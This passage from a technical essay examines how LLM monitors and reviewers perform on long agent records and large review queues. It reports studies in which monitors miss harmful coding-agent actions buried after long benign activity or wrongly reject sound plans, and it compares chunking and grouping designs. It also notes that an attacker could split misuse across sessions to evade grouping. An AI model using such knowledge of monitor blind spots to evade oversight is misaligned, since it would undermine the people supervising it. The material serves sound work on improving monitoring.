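The sessions were synthetic, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The task was narrow, since a monitor given the rule only had to find one value in each record and check it against the rule. Most monitors have to recognise harm without knowing what form it will take. The value was also always at the midpoint of the record, where some models have done worst in retrieval tests.

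### Missed harm in much longer records

Longer records of real work are harder to review for reasons besides their length. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that models identify the decisive error in an agent's failed run less often when the record is longer. But longer runs also contain more errors, which gives the model more wrong answers to choose from. In a sample of 50 failed runs, each run averaged 7.6 errors, only one of which was decisive.

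*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a similar decline among models that evaluate agents' records. Their accuracy was fairly steady below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Random errors would lower accuracy to chance but not below it, so unless the samples were too small to tell, something in the long records must have led these evaluators towards the wrong answer.

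Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, isolated the effect of length by showing monitors the same harmful actions by coding agents in short and long records. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the actions 2 to 30 times as often when they came after 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity. Earlier tests of monitors rarely used records longer than 100,000 tokens, but coding agents' records often exceed 500,000, so those tests probably overstated how well monitors perform in use.

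The monitor with the largest ratio is not necessarily the worst one to use on long records, because the ratio also depends on how often the monitor missed harm in short records. A thirtyfold rise is possible only if the miss rate in short records was at most 3.3%. A twofold rise could take the miss rate from 2% to 4%, or from 40% to 80%.

It is also unclear whether the monitors lost sensitivity or began to require stronger evidence before flagging something. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions so that each model wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean records, but they did not measure this rate precisely. As with Anthropic's testers, false alarms are so rare that it would take hundreds of clean records to tell the two explanations apart.

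More reasoning, repeated checks as the record grew, and reminders of the task each reduced misses in some tests, but none fully solved the problem.

### Sound work that monitors reject

There appears to be no published repeat of Martin and Roger's test on later models. The closest evidence on newer monitors comes from Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, and it shows the opposite error. Their monitors had to approve or reject an agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out. The plans came in pairs that differed only in the last action, which was correct in one and contained a plausible mistake in the other, such as ordering the wrong version of a product. The researchers varied how many actions the monitor reviewed at once. Two of the newer monitors gave these results on retail customer service:

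| Actions reviewed at once | Opus 4.8: mistakes caught | Opus 4.8: sound plans rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: mistakes caught | GPT-5.6 Sol: sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.5% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 19.4% | 100% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 32.3% | 99.0% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 74.2% | 99.5% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 50% on longer plans because it rejected every eight-action plan. Counting only the mistakes caught would hide this decline, since both monitors caught slightly more of them on longer plans. The retail tasks supplied only 31 sound plans, but the decline is too large to be chance. On a second set of tasks, with 200 sound plans, Opus 4.8's rate of false rejections rose from 31% to 70%.

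This apparent long-context degradation came partly from missing information, not from the amount of text, since the eight-action prompts were shorter than the single-action ones. When the monitor reviewed a single action, it could see the results of everything the agent had already done, but when it reviewed eight, it had no results for the first seven because they had not happened yet. Han and colleagues supplied those results to an older monitor, Llama 3.3 70B, and its false rejections of eight-action retail plans fell from 94% to 29%. When they added neutral padding instead, it rejected 97%. On the second set of tasks, supplying the results removed only 38% of the increase.

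The monitors increasingly treated a missing result as evidence of an error, although they were told that it never is. Like the models in Kruthof's experiment, they did not apply a rule they had been given.

Han and colleagues also had the monitors estimate the probability of an error, which helps separate sensitivity from criterion. On the retail tasks, every monitor got worse at ranking faulty plans above sound ones as the plans grew longer, so sensitivity fell. On the second set, they found no change in the newer monitors' rankings between two actions and eight, so any further rise in rejections there probably came from a looser criterion. Long records may loosen the criterion too. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that monitors reading more than 30,000 tokens could become more suspicious of harmless work than of harmful work.

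### More evidence and the same misses

The missing results helped Llama because it needed them to judge the plan. Extra material doesn't help a monitor that already has the evidence and fails to act on it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, 86 of which had fixed rules about forbidden actions. In one task, the agent had to notify a "Manager Zhang", and the contact list held three people named Zhang. The agent broke a rule if it wrote to any of them without first asking which Zhang was meant. Software checked the agents' actions against the rules.

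The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Flash the full conversations, including every action, and the source code of the checks. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the software had found in five agents' work. When they added the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and wrongly flagged two of 50 clean runs, having flagged none without the logs. Its balanced accuracy fell from 78% to 76%, which could easily be chance, but the logs didn't help. Across 14 agents, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations when it had only the conversations and the code.

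The software could not have missed any of the 27 cases, because they were the ones it had flagged. The comparison provides no evidence about violations that no rule covered. But two people reviewed the 12 disputed cases without knowing which system had flagged them, and finally judged all 12 to be real violations.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the judge could not reliably apply a rule over a long context. But they did not vary the length, and the records were fairly short. For two of the agents, the context peaked at about 32,000 and 49,000 tokens. The judge also sometimes excused the agent's actions, which could happen at any length. The experiment is stronger evidence that more material doesn't always help than that long records do harm.

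Gemini 3 Flash's scores matched human scores on 96 of 100 open-ended questions about the same kind of task, such as how well an agent had written something, but it had trouble applying fixed rules. Ordinary software applies such rules in the same way from the first line of a log to the last. When a rule is precise enough for software to check, using a model to apply it adds a source of error that becomes harder to spot as records get longer.

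### Testing a monitor at the length it will read

Xu's results show why a monitor's performance on long records can't be safely predicted from its score on short ones or from an average over several models. Anyone running a monitor has to test that particular model on records as long as those it will read. The test needs both harmful and harmless records, short and long, because on long records Martin and Roger's monitors missed more harm, while Han and colleagues' monitors rejected more sound work.

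Detecting a smaller decline in a monitor's performance requires more test records. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions in short records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% in long records, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester would need about 15 harmful records of each length. Detecting a rise to 10% would take about 430 of each length. At 800,000 tokens per record, the long ones would total 344 million tokens. A small test can therefore reveal a large rise in misses but could easily overlook a doubling, the smallest increase that Martin and Roger report.

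## Splitting the queue and catching problems that span items

Suppose proposals 12 and 70 both charge the same laser to their budgets. Each looks sound alone, so a reviewer can catch the double charge only if both proposals, or good enough notes on them, are in one context. The harm from splitting the queue depends on how often it separates linked proposals and how well the model would spot the links if it read everything together.

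### How often linked proposals meet

Deal the 96 proposals at random into four chunks of 24. Wherever the first of two linked proposals lands, 23 of the other 95 places are in its chunk, so the two meet with probability 23/95, or 24%. Three linked proposals all meet with probability 23/95 × 22/94, or just under 6%. For n proposals in chunks of k, the chance for a pair is

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

| Chunk size | Chunks | Two linked proposals meet | Three linked proposals meet |
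|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 12% | 1% |
| 24 | 4 | 24% | 6% |
| 48 | 2 | 49% | 24% |
| 96 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Reviewers can still catch some problems that span items after the queue is split. To check whether the budgets together exceed the fund, each chunk's reviewer can report a subtotal and software can add the four. Software can also add counts. A supplier that appears in 12 proposals will turn up about three times per chunk, which might not look odd, but the total would. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue) makes a similar point about AI agents, that the record of one run can't show what an agent does systematically and many important failures emerge only across many runs. For problems like these, each chunk's reviewer should report the number and leave the judgement to whoever has the total.

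No subtotal reveals the laser. Someone has to match one proposal's equipment against another's.

### Putting every pair together

One way to ensure that every two proposals appear together in at least one prompt is to divide the queue into eight groups of 12 and put two groups in each prompt. There are 28 ways to pair the groups, so this takes 28 prompts of 24 proposals instead of four. Each proposal appears in seven prompts, so the reviewer reads seven times as much.

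A less obvious plan needs only 20 prompts. It divides the queue into 16 groups of six and arranges them in a four-by-four grid. Each row and each column makes one prompt of 24 proposals, which gives eight prompts. The other 12 come from three Latin squares, which are four-by-four grids with each of four letters appearing once in every row and column. Within each square, the groups with the same letter share a prompt. With a suitable set of three squares, every two groups share exactly one prompt, and the total reading is five times the original. Twenty is the minimum with 24 proposals per prompt, because each proposal must appear with 95 others, at most 23 at a time, and so needs at least five prompts.

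Random reshuffling is simpler but leaves gaps. After r random deals into four chunks, a linked pair has met at least once with probability

1 − (72/95)^r

That comes to 75% after five deals and 86% after seven. Reaching 95% takes 11 deals, or 44 prompts.

Larger sets of linked proposals are much harder to cover. In the 28-prompt plan, three linked proposals share a prompt only if at least two of them are in the same group, which happens 32% of the time. Splitting the proposals into twelve groups of eight and putting three groups in each prompt would bring every trio together, but it would take 220 prompts and read each proposal 55 times.

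Repeated reading also gives a reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 2% of sound proposals on each reading, its errors are independent, and one flag in seven readings is enough for rejection, it will reject 13% of sound proposals. It is safer to take the verdict on each proposal from one reading and use the remaining prompts only to ask about links. Even then, because the queue contains 4,560 pairs, a reviewer that reported a false link for one pair in a thousand would raise four or five false alarms, possibly more than the number of real links.

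### When chunking finds more

Let x be the share of all problems that a reviewer can see only by comparing two proposals. For recall, borrow GPT-5.4's figures from the literature screening, 0.83 in separate files and 0.67 all at once. A reviewer working in chunks finds 83% of the single-proposal problems, and 83% of the linked ones whose two halves happen to meet:

0.83(1 − x) + 0.83 × (23/95)x = 0.83 − 0.63x

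A reviewer with the whole queue in context finds 67% of all problems. Chunking finds the same share when about 25% of problems (0.16/0.63) are linked pairs. It finds 77% if one problem in ten is a linked pair, and 58% if four in ten are.

The borrowed figures come from abstracts in batches of about 100 and 1,131, so they only illustrate what might happen with 24 and 96 proposals. The calculation also ignores false alarms, treats every problem as equally serious, and assumes that linked proposals are scattered at random. Its most doubtful assumption is that a model with the whole queue in context finds problems that span proposals as often as problems within a single proposal.

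The reason to keep the queue in one piece is to let the reviewer catch problems that span items, but models seem to get worse at combining items as the text grows. *Oolong* (2025) tests this ability with questions whose answers depend on many items spread through a text. GPT-5 scored 85.6 on texts of 8,000 tokens, 76.1 at 32,000 and 46.4 at 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro fell less, from 90.9 to 62.4 over the same range.

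To drop the assumption, let f be the share of linked problems that the model finds with the whole queue in context, and g the share it finds when both proposals are in one chunk. Chunking then wins until x reaches

0.16 / (0.16 + f − 0.24g)

GPT-5's scores at roughly the lengths of one chunk and of the whole queue suggest about 0.80 for g and 0.53 for f, which raises the break-even point from 25% to 32%. If f were 0.40, the break-even point would be 44%, and if f were below about 0.19, chunking would win whatever the mix. These estimates are rough because Oolong scores don't measure recall on faults, but they show that the simple calculation probably overestimates how well the single long context performs.

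### Three sources of loss

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a general account of when splitting helps. In their set-up, worker models each read one chunk and write notes, and a manager model combines the notes into an answer. They name three things that can go wrong. The answer may depend on connections between chunks that are missing from the notes (task noise). Workers may make errors, and make more of them as their chunks get longer (model noise). The manager may combine good notes badly (aggregator noise).

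They express these as factors that multiply:

final score / perfect score = task × aggregator × model

The task factor is the score an ideal manager would get from perfect notes, divided by the maximum score. The aggregator factor is the actual manager's score on perfect notes divided by the ideal manager's score on the same notes. The model factor is the actual manager's score on the workers' real notes divided by its score on perfect ones. For example, if an ideal manager would find 90% of the problems in a queue from perfect notes, and the actual manager would find 81% from those notes but finds 65% from the real ones, the factors are 0.9, 0.9 and about 0.8.

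This equation is true by construction because the intermediate scores cancel out, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful because it separates faults that need different remedies. The task factor depends on the form of the notes as well as on the task. If workers hand over only verdicts, even the best manager cannot discover the double-charged laser, whereas a spreadsheet can find it if the notes list every piece of equipment with its serial number.

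Nobody can observe perfect notes, so the researchers looked for signs of each kind of loss by varying the chunk size. These are the scores of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, on texts of 128,000 tokens:

| Task | Whole text | Chunks of 64,000 | Chunks of 16,000 | Chunks of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.15 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
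| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Summarise | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Name a character hidden in a script | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The last row shows the pattern expected from task noise. Identifying the speaker requires following the characters' interactions through the script, and smaller chunks include fewer of those interactions. But the model named the right character only 18% of the time even with the whole script, so the task leaves little room to measure how much splitting reduces accuracy.

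The open questions follow this pattern less closely. Cutting the text in half lowered the score by 15 points, while cutting it into eight raised it by 7. Anyone who tried only halves would have concluded that splitting was harmful. Xu and colleagues recommend first trying each chunk size on a few documents. With five documents per size, this method picked a best-scoring size for open questions in all three models they tested, and on summaries its pick scored at most 0.04 below the best. With three documents, it picked 2,000-token chunks for Llama, and the score was 0.55 instead of 0.63.

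A weaker model reading chunks can beat a stronger one reading the whole text. On the number task, GPT-4o mini scored 0.11 with the whole text and up to 0.55 in chunks, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o with the whole text. Xu and colleagues define loss as the negative logarithm of the score. They prove that the weaker model must win beyond some length if the stronger model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and the loss per chunk stays bounded. The proof is sound, but the evidence for the first condition is mixed. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini's loss on the number task more than doubled, from 0.99 to 2.21, but GPT-4o's rose from 0.62 to 1.11, slightly less than double. GPT-4o also looked up values perfectly at every length, so chunking could not reduce its loss on that task.

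The number task also shows how instructions can cause aggregator noise. If each worker is asked for the second-smallest number in its chunk, the manager can't reliably find the second-smallest number in the whole list, because it never receives the smallest number in each chunk. In the version that works, a planner model rewrites the instructions so that each worker returns its two smallest numbers. Similarly, a worker reviewing a chunk of proposals should list the charges instead of only looking for duplicates within the chunk, so that a later step can find duplicates across chunks.

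### Splitting work that a model could do whole

*Lost in Decomposition* (2026) reports that splitting hurts performance on documents whose parts are strongly connected, as the account of task noise predicts. The effect of splitting also depends on the model, since one model can do better with a text whole while another does better with the same text in pieces.

Splitting a long text can help one model and hurt another on the same benchmark. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) gives the clearest example. It reproduced recursive language models, which write code to pass pieces of a long text to further model calls and then combine the replies. This method raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on Oolong from zero to 42.1% but cut Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60.0%. The connections between items were the same for both models, but Kimi K2 could already handle the whole text, so splitting could remove little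 confusion and added errors of its own. DeepSeek's score of zero suggests that it was failing outright on the whole text, perhaps by returning no usable answer, and almost any method would improve on that.

Splitting the pieces again made both models worse, at 33.7% for DeepSeek and 55.0% for Kimi K2. The paper attributes this to formatting errors and redundant loops that compounded as sub-models made further calls. Each extra layer of delegation can also lose information.

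Results for GPT-5 fall between those two. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports scores on 199 Oolong questions with texts from 1,000 to 4 million tokens long. GPT-5 scored 59.2% with the text placed directly in its context, 64.4% as a recursive model and 71.8% as a coding agent. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the recursive model's lead over the plain prompt could be chance, but the coding agent's larger lead is less likely to be.

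Oolong mostly requires counting, which can be done one entry at a time. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 harder tasks in which the model must list every pair of entries that meets some condition. The work can grow with the square of the number of entries. A queue of 192 proposals has 18,336 pairs, about four times as many as a queue of 96. The paper notes that many questions about pairs can be answered in one pass through the entries, and its tasks rule out this shortcut by asking for the pairs themselves.

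A reviewer should look for such shortcuts. To find equipment charged twice, a model can extract the serial numbers from each proposal, and software can sort the list so that duplicates are next to each other. This takes 96 readings and no comparison of whole proposals. This method fails when nobody knows what to extract. For example, two field studies might each need the same meadow left undisturbed in the same month, and serial numbers would not reveal the conflict.

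### What neighbours add to a verdict

Reading items together may also improve the verdict on each one, even when no problem spans them. Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, had three models rate how well passages answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The models rated passages one at a time or in batches, either once or 15 times with the ratings averaged. For most of the batched versions, the researchers reshuffled the passages before each repeat. These are GPT-4o's results on searches of legal documents. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 if every relevant passage gets a higher rating than every irrelevant one:

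| Passages per query | How GPT-4o rated them | One pass | Average of 15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One at a time | 32 | 41 |
| 30 | Shuffled batches of 10 | 31 | 46 |
| 30 | All 30 together, shuffled | 30 | 45 |
| 90 | One at a time | 20 | 29 |
| 90 | Shuffled batches of 30 | 20 | 36 |
| 90 | All 90 together, shuffled | 14 | 29 |

Showing a model other items alongside the one it was judging did not help on a single pass. After 15 passes, some form of shuffled batching scored best for every model and dataset in the study.

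Averaging repeated ratings helps more when passages are rated in batches than when they are rated alone. In a batch, a passage's neighbours and their order influence its rating, and averaging over fifteen shuffles cancels much of that influence. A passage on its own gets an identical prompt each time, so averaging removes only the randomness in the model's choice of words. Korikov and colleagues suggest that the wider context of a batch produces a more useful variety of ratings.

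Part of the gain might come simply from breaking ties. Two passages that each get a 2 on all 15 solo readings are tied, but in shuffled batches one might average 2.1 and the other 1.7, which raises the score if that order is right. A reviewer who only has to approve or reject would benefit less from such fine distinctions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from breaking ties and how much from real comparison, so it is weaker evidence for batching approvals than for batching a ranking.

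Rating 90 passages in batches of 30, 15 times over, takes 45 prompts, half as many as rating each passage once on its own, but the model reads every passage 15 times. Splitting the 96 proposals at random into chunks of 24, 15 times over, would also put 98% of all pairs in the same chunk at least once, so one could use the same prompts to collect ratings and check for links between proposals.

Near the end of batches of 90, the models gave relevant and irrelevant passages almost the same ratings, which resembles fatigue in a human grader. In batches of 30, they told the two apart fairly consistently throughout. All 90 passages were in the context from the start, so growing length can't explain why the later ratings were worse. The reply format might explain it, because the prompt asked for an unlabeled list of ratings, and a model that skipped one passage would attach every later rating to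 the wrong one. Having the model write each passage's number beside its rating would show whether it was losing its place. An operator reviewing proposals in batches should ask for such labels anyway.

### Grouping similar records

Large collections have too many pairs of records for every pair to be reviewed together. Ten thousand agent sessions form about 50 million pairs, and randomly dividing the sessions into groups of 20 would put only 0.2% of linked pairs in the same group. The groups therefore have to be based on what the records contain. Meerkat, which Stein and colleagues published in April 2026, groups similar agent records and then investigates the groups that look promising.

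How good the grouping must be follows from the earlier calculation. If sorting brings together a share s of the linked pairs, a reviewer working in chunks finds

0.83[1 − (1 − s)x]

of all problems. This beats 0.67 for every possible x once s exceeds 0.67/0.83, or 81%. Sorting that reunites half of the linked pairs would still leave chunking ahead until 39% of problems were cross-item, compared with 25% for random chunks. Even crude sorting by department or supplier could therefore be worth the trouble.

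Grouping items by similarity works well for repeats, since two proposals that charge for the same laser will probably describe it in similar words. It is much less reliable for items that complement each other. Someone who wants to defraud a company could use one account to gather the names of its suppliers and another to design an invoice template. Each session looks harmless, and the two have little text in common. Grouping by shared facts, such as a payment address or a file that both sessions accessed, is more likely to connect them. A careful attacker would avoid leaving such traces. A reviewer could counter by grouping the same records in several ways, but would then have to read them several times.

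Anthropic's Clio system summarises ordinary conversations and groups them to find patterns across many users. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* says this is needed because people send millions of messages a day. Anthropic also runs a separate system that summarises interactions to flag individual harms. It gives that system a list of potential harms but also tells it to flag overtly harmful use that isn't on the list. Searching for patterns separately from single bad cases is also a sensible way to divide up a queue of proposals.

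### Comparing the designs

With 500 tokens of instructions and 1,000 per proposal, the main ways to review the queue compare as follows. The carried summary is 2,000 tokens long, and each record in the last row is 100:

| Design | Prompts | Tokens read | Linked pairs that share a context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal per prompt | 96 | 144,000 | None |
| Random chunks of 24 | 4 | 98,000 | 24% |
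| Chunks of 24 that overlap by four | 5 | 114,500 | 26% |
| Chunks of 24 with a carried summary | 4 | 104,000 | 24%, the rest through the summary |
| Every pair together | 20 | 490,000 | All |
| Whole queue at once | 1 | 96,500 | All |
| One proposal per prompt, then one pass over short records | 97 | 154,100 | All, through the records |

Reviewing each proposal alone misses every link between proposals. Putting the instructions and three checked examples before each proposal would also add about 317,000 tokens over the whole queue, though software that reuses its processing of an identical opening can handle most of them with little compute.

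Overlapping the chunks, a common precaution, does almost nothing to bring scattered linked proposals together. An overlap of four proposals raises the chance that a linked pair shares a chunk from 24% to 26%, but adds 17% more reading. Xu and colleagues also found little benefit from overlapping chunks by 1,000 tokens. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, Llama's score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 when the chunks overlapped, and its score on hidden characters stayed at 0.07. Overlap is meant to keep a passage whole when a chunk boundary would split it. A queue of separate proposals can be divided without splitting any of them, so an operator would do better to use the extra reading for a second random split of the queue, or for sorting.

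A carried summary gives each chunk's reviewer notes on the earlier chunks. But when the model summarizes proposal 12's budget, nothing in its context shows that the laser is important, because proposal 70 is still two chunks away. By the last chunk, a 2,000-token summary covers 72 proposals at about 28 tokens each, enough for a title and a budget total but not a list of equipment. If the summary kept the linking detail half the time, 62% of linked pairs could be found. Errors in the summary would also carry over from chunk to chunk, a problem that software-verified summaries avoid.

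Letting everything accumulate in the context also has a drawback. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four open models searching for information gave up or settled for an uncertain answer more often as their contexts grew, and that managing the context reduced this. A reviewer looking for links across a queue might stop early in the same way, and its report of "no links found" would look the same as one from a thorough search.

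Separate passes work best for the 96 proposals if someone can foresee the kinds of links between them. In the first pass, the model judges each proposal alone and fills in a short record of its applicants, payees, equipment, sites and dates. Software then matches identical entries. In the second pass, the model reads all 96 records together, which takes only about 10,000 tokens, and looks for less exact connections, such as a company spelled two ways. It then rereads both proposals in full for each suspected pair. Twenty suspected pairs would add 50,000 tokens, for a total of about 204,000, less than half the number needed to put every pair together.

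The form of the record determines which problems this design can miss. It would miss the clash over the meadow unless the record included what each study needs from its site. A free-text field for unusual conditions would help, as would reading a few random chunks of complete proposals to find the kinds of link missing from the records. Summaries also don't make harmful behaviour easy to recognise. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that agents operating computers were substantially harder to monitor than chatbots, even when the monitors used summaries built up in layers.

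An operator can compare the designs on real material by planting links between proposals. This involves giving two sound proposals the same serial number, placing them far apart and counting how often each design finds the duplicate. About 30 planted pairs per design would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a design that finds 80% of links from one that finds 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The pairs should be spread over several queues, because the model would soon start checking for duplicates if one queue contained many. Some pairs should have links that the record has no field for, because a test using only serial numbers would overstate the performance of a form that lists them.
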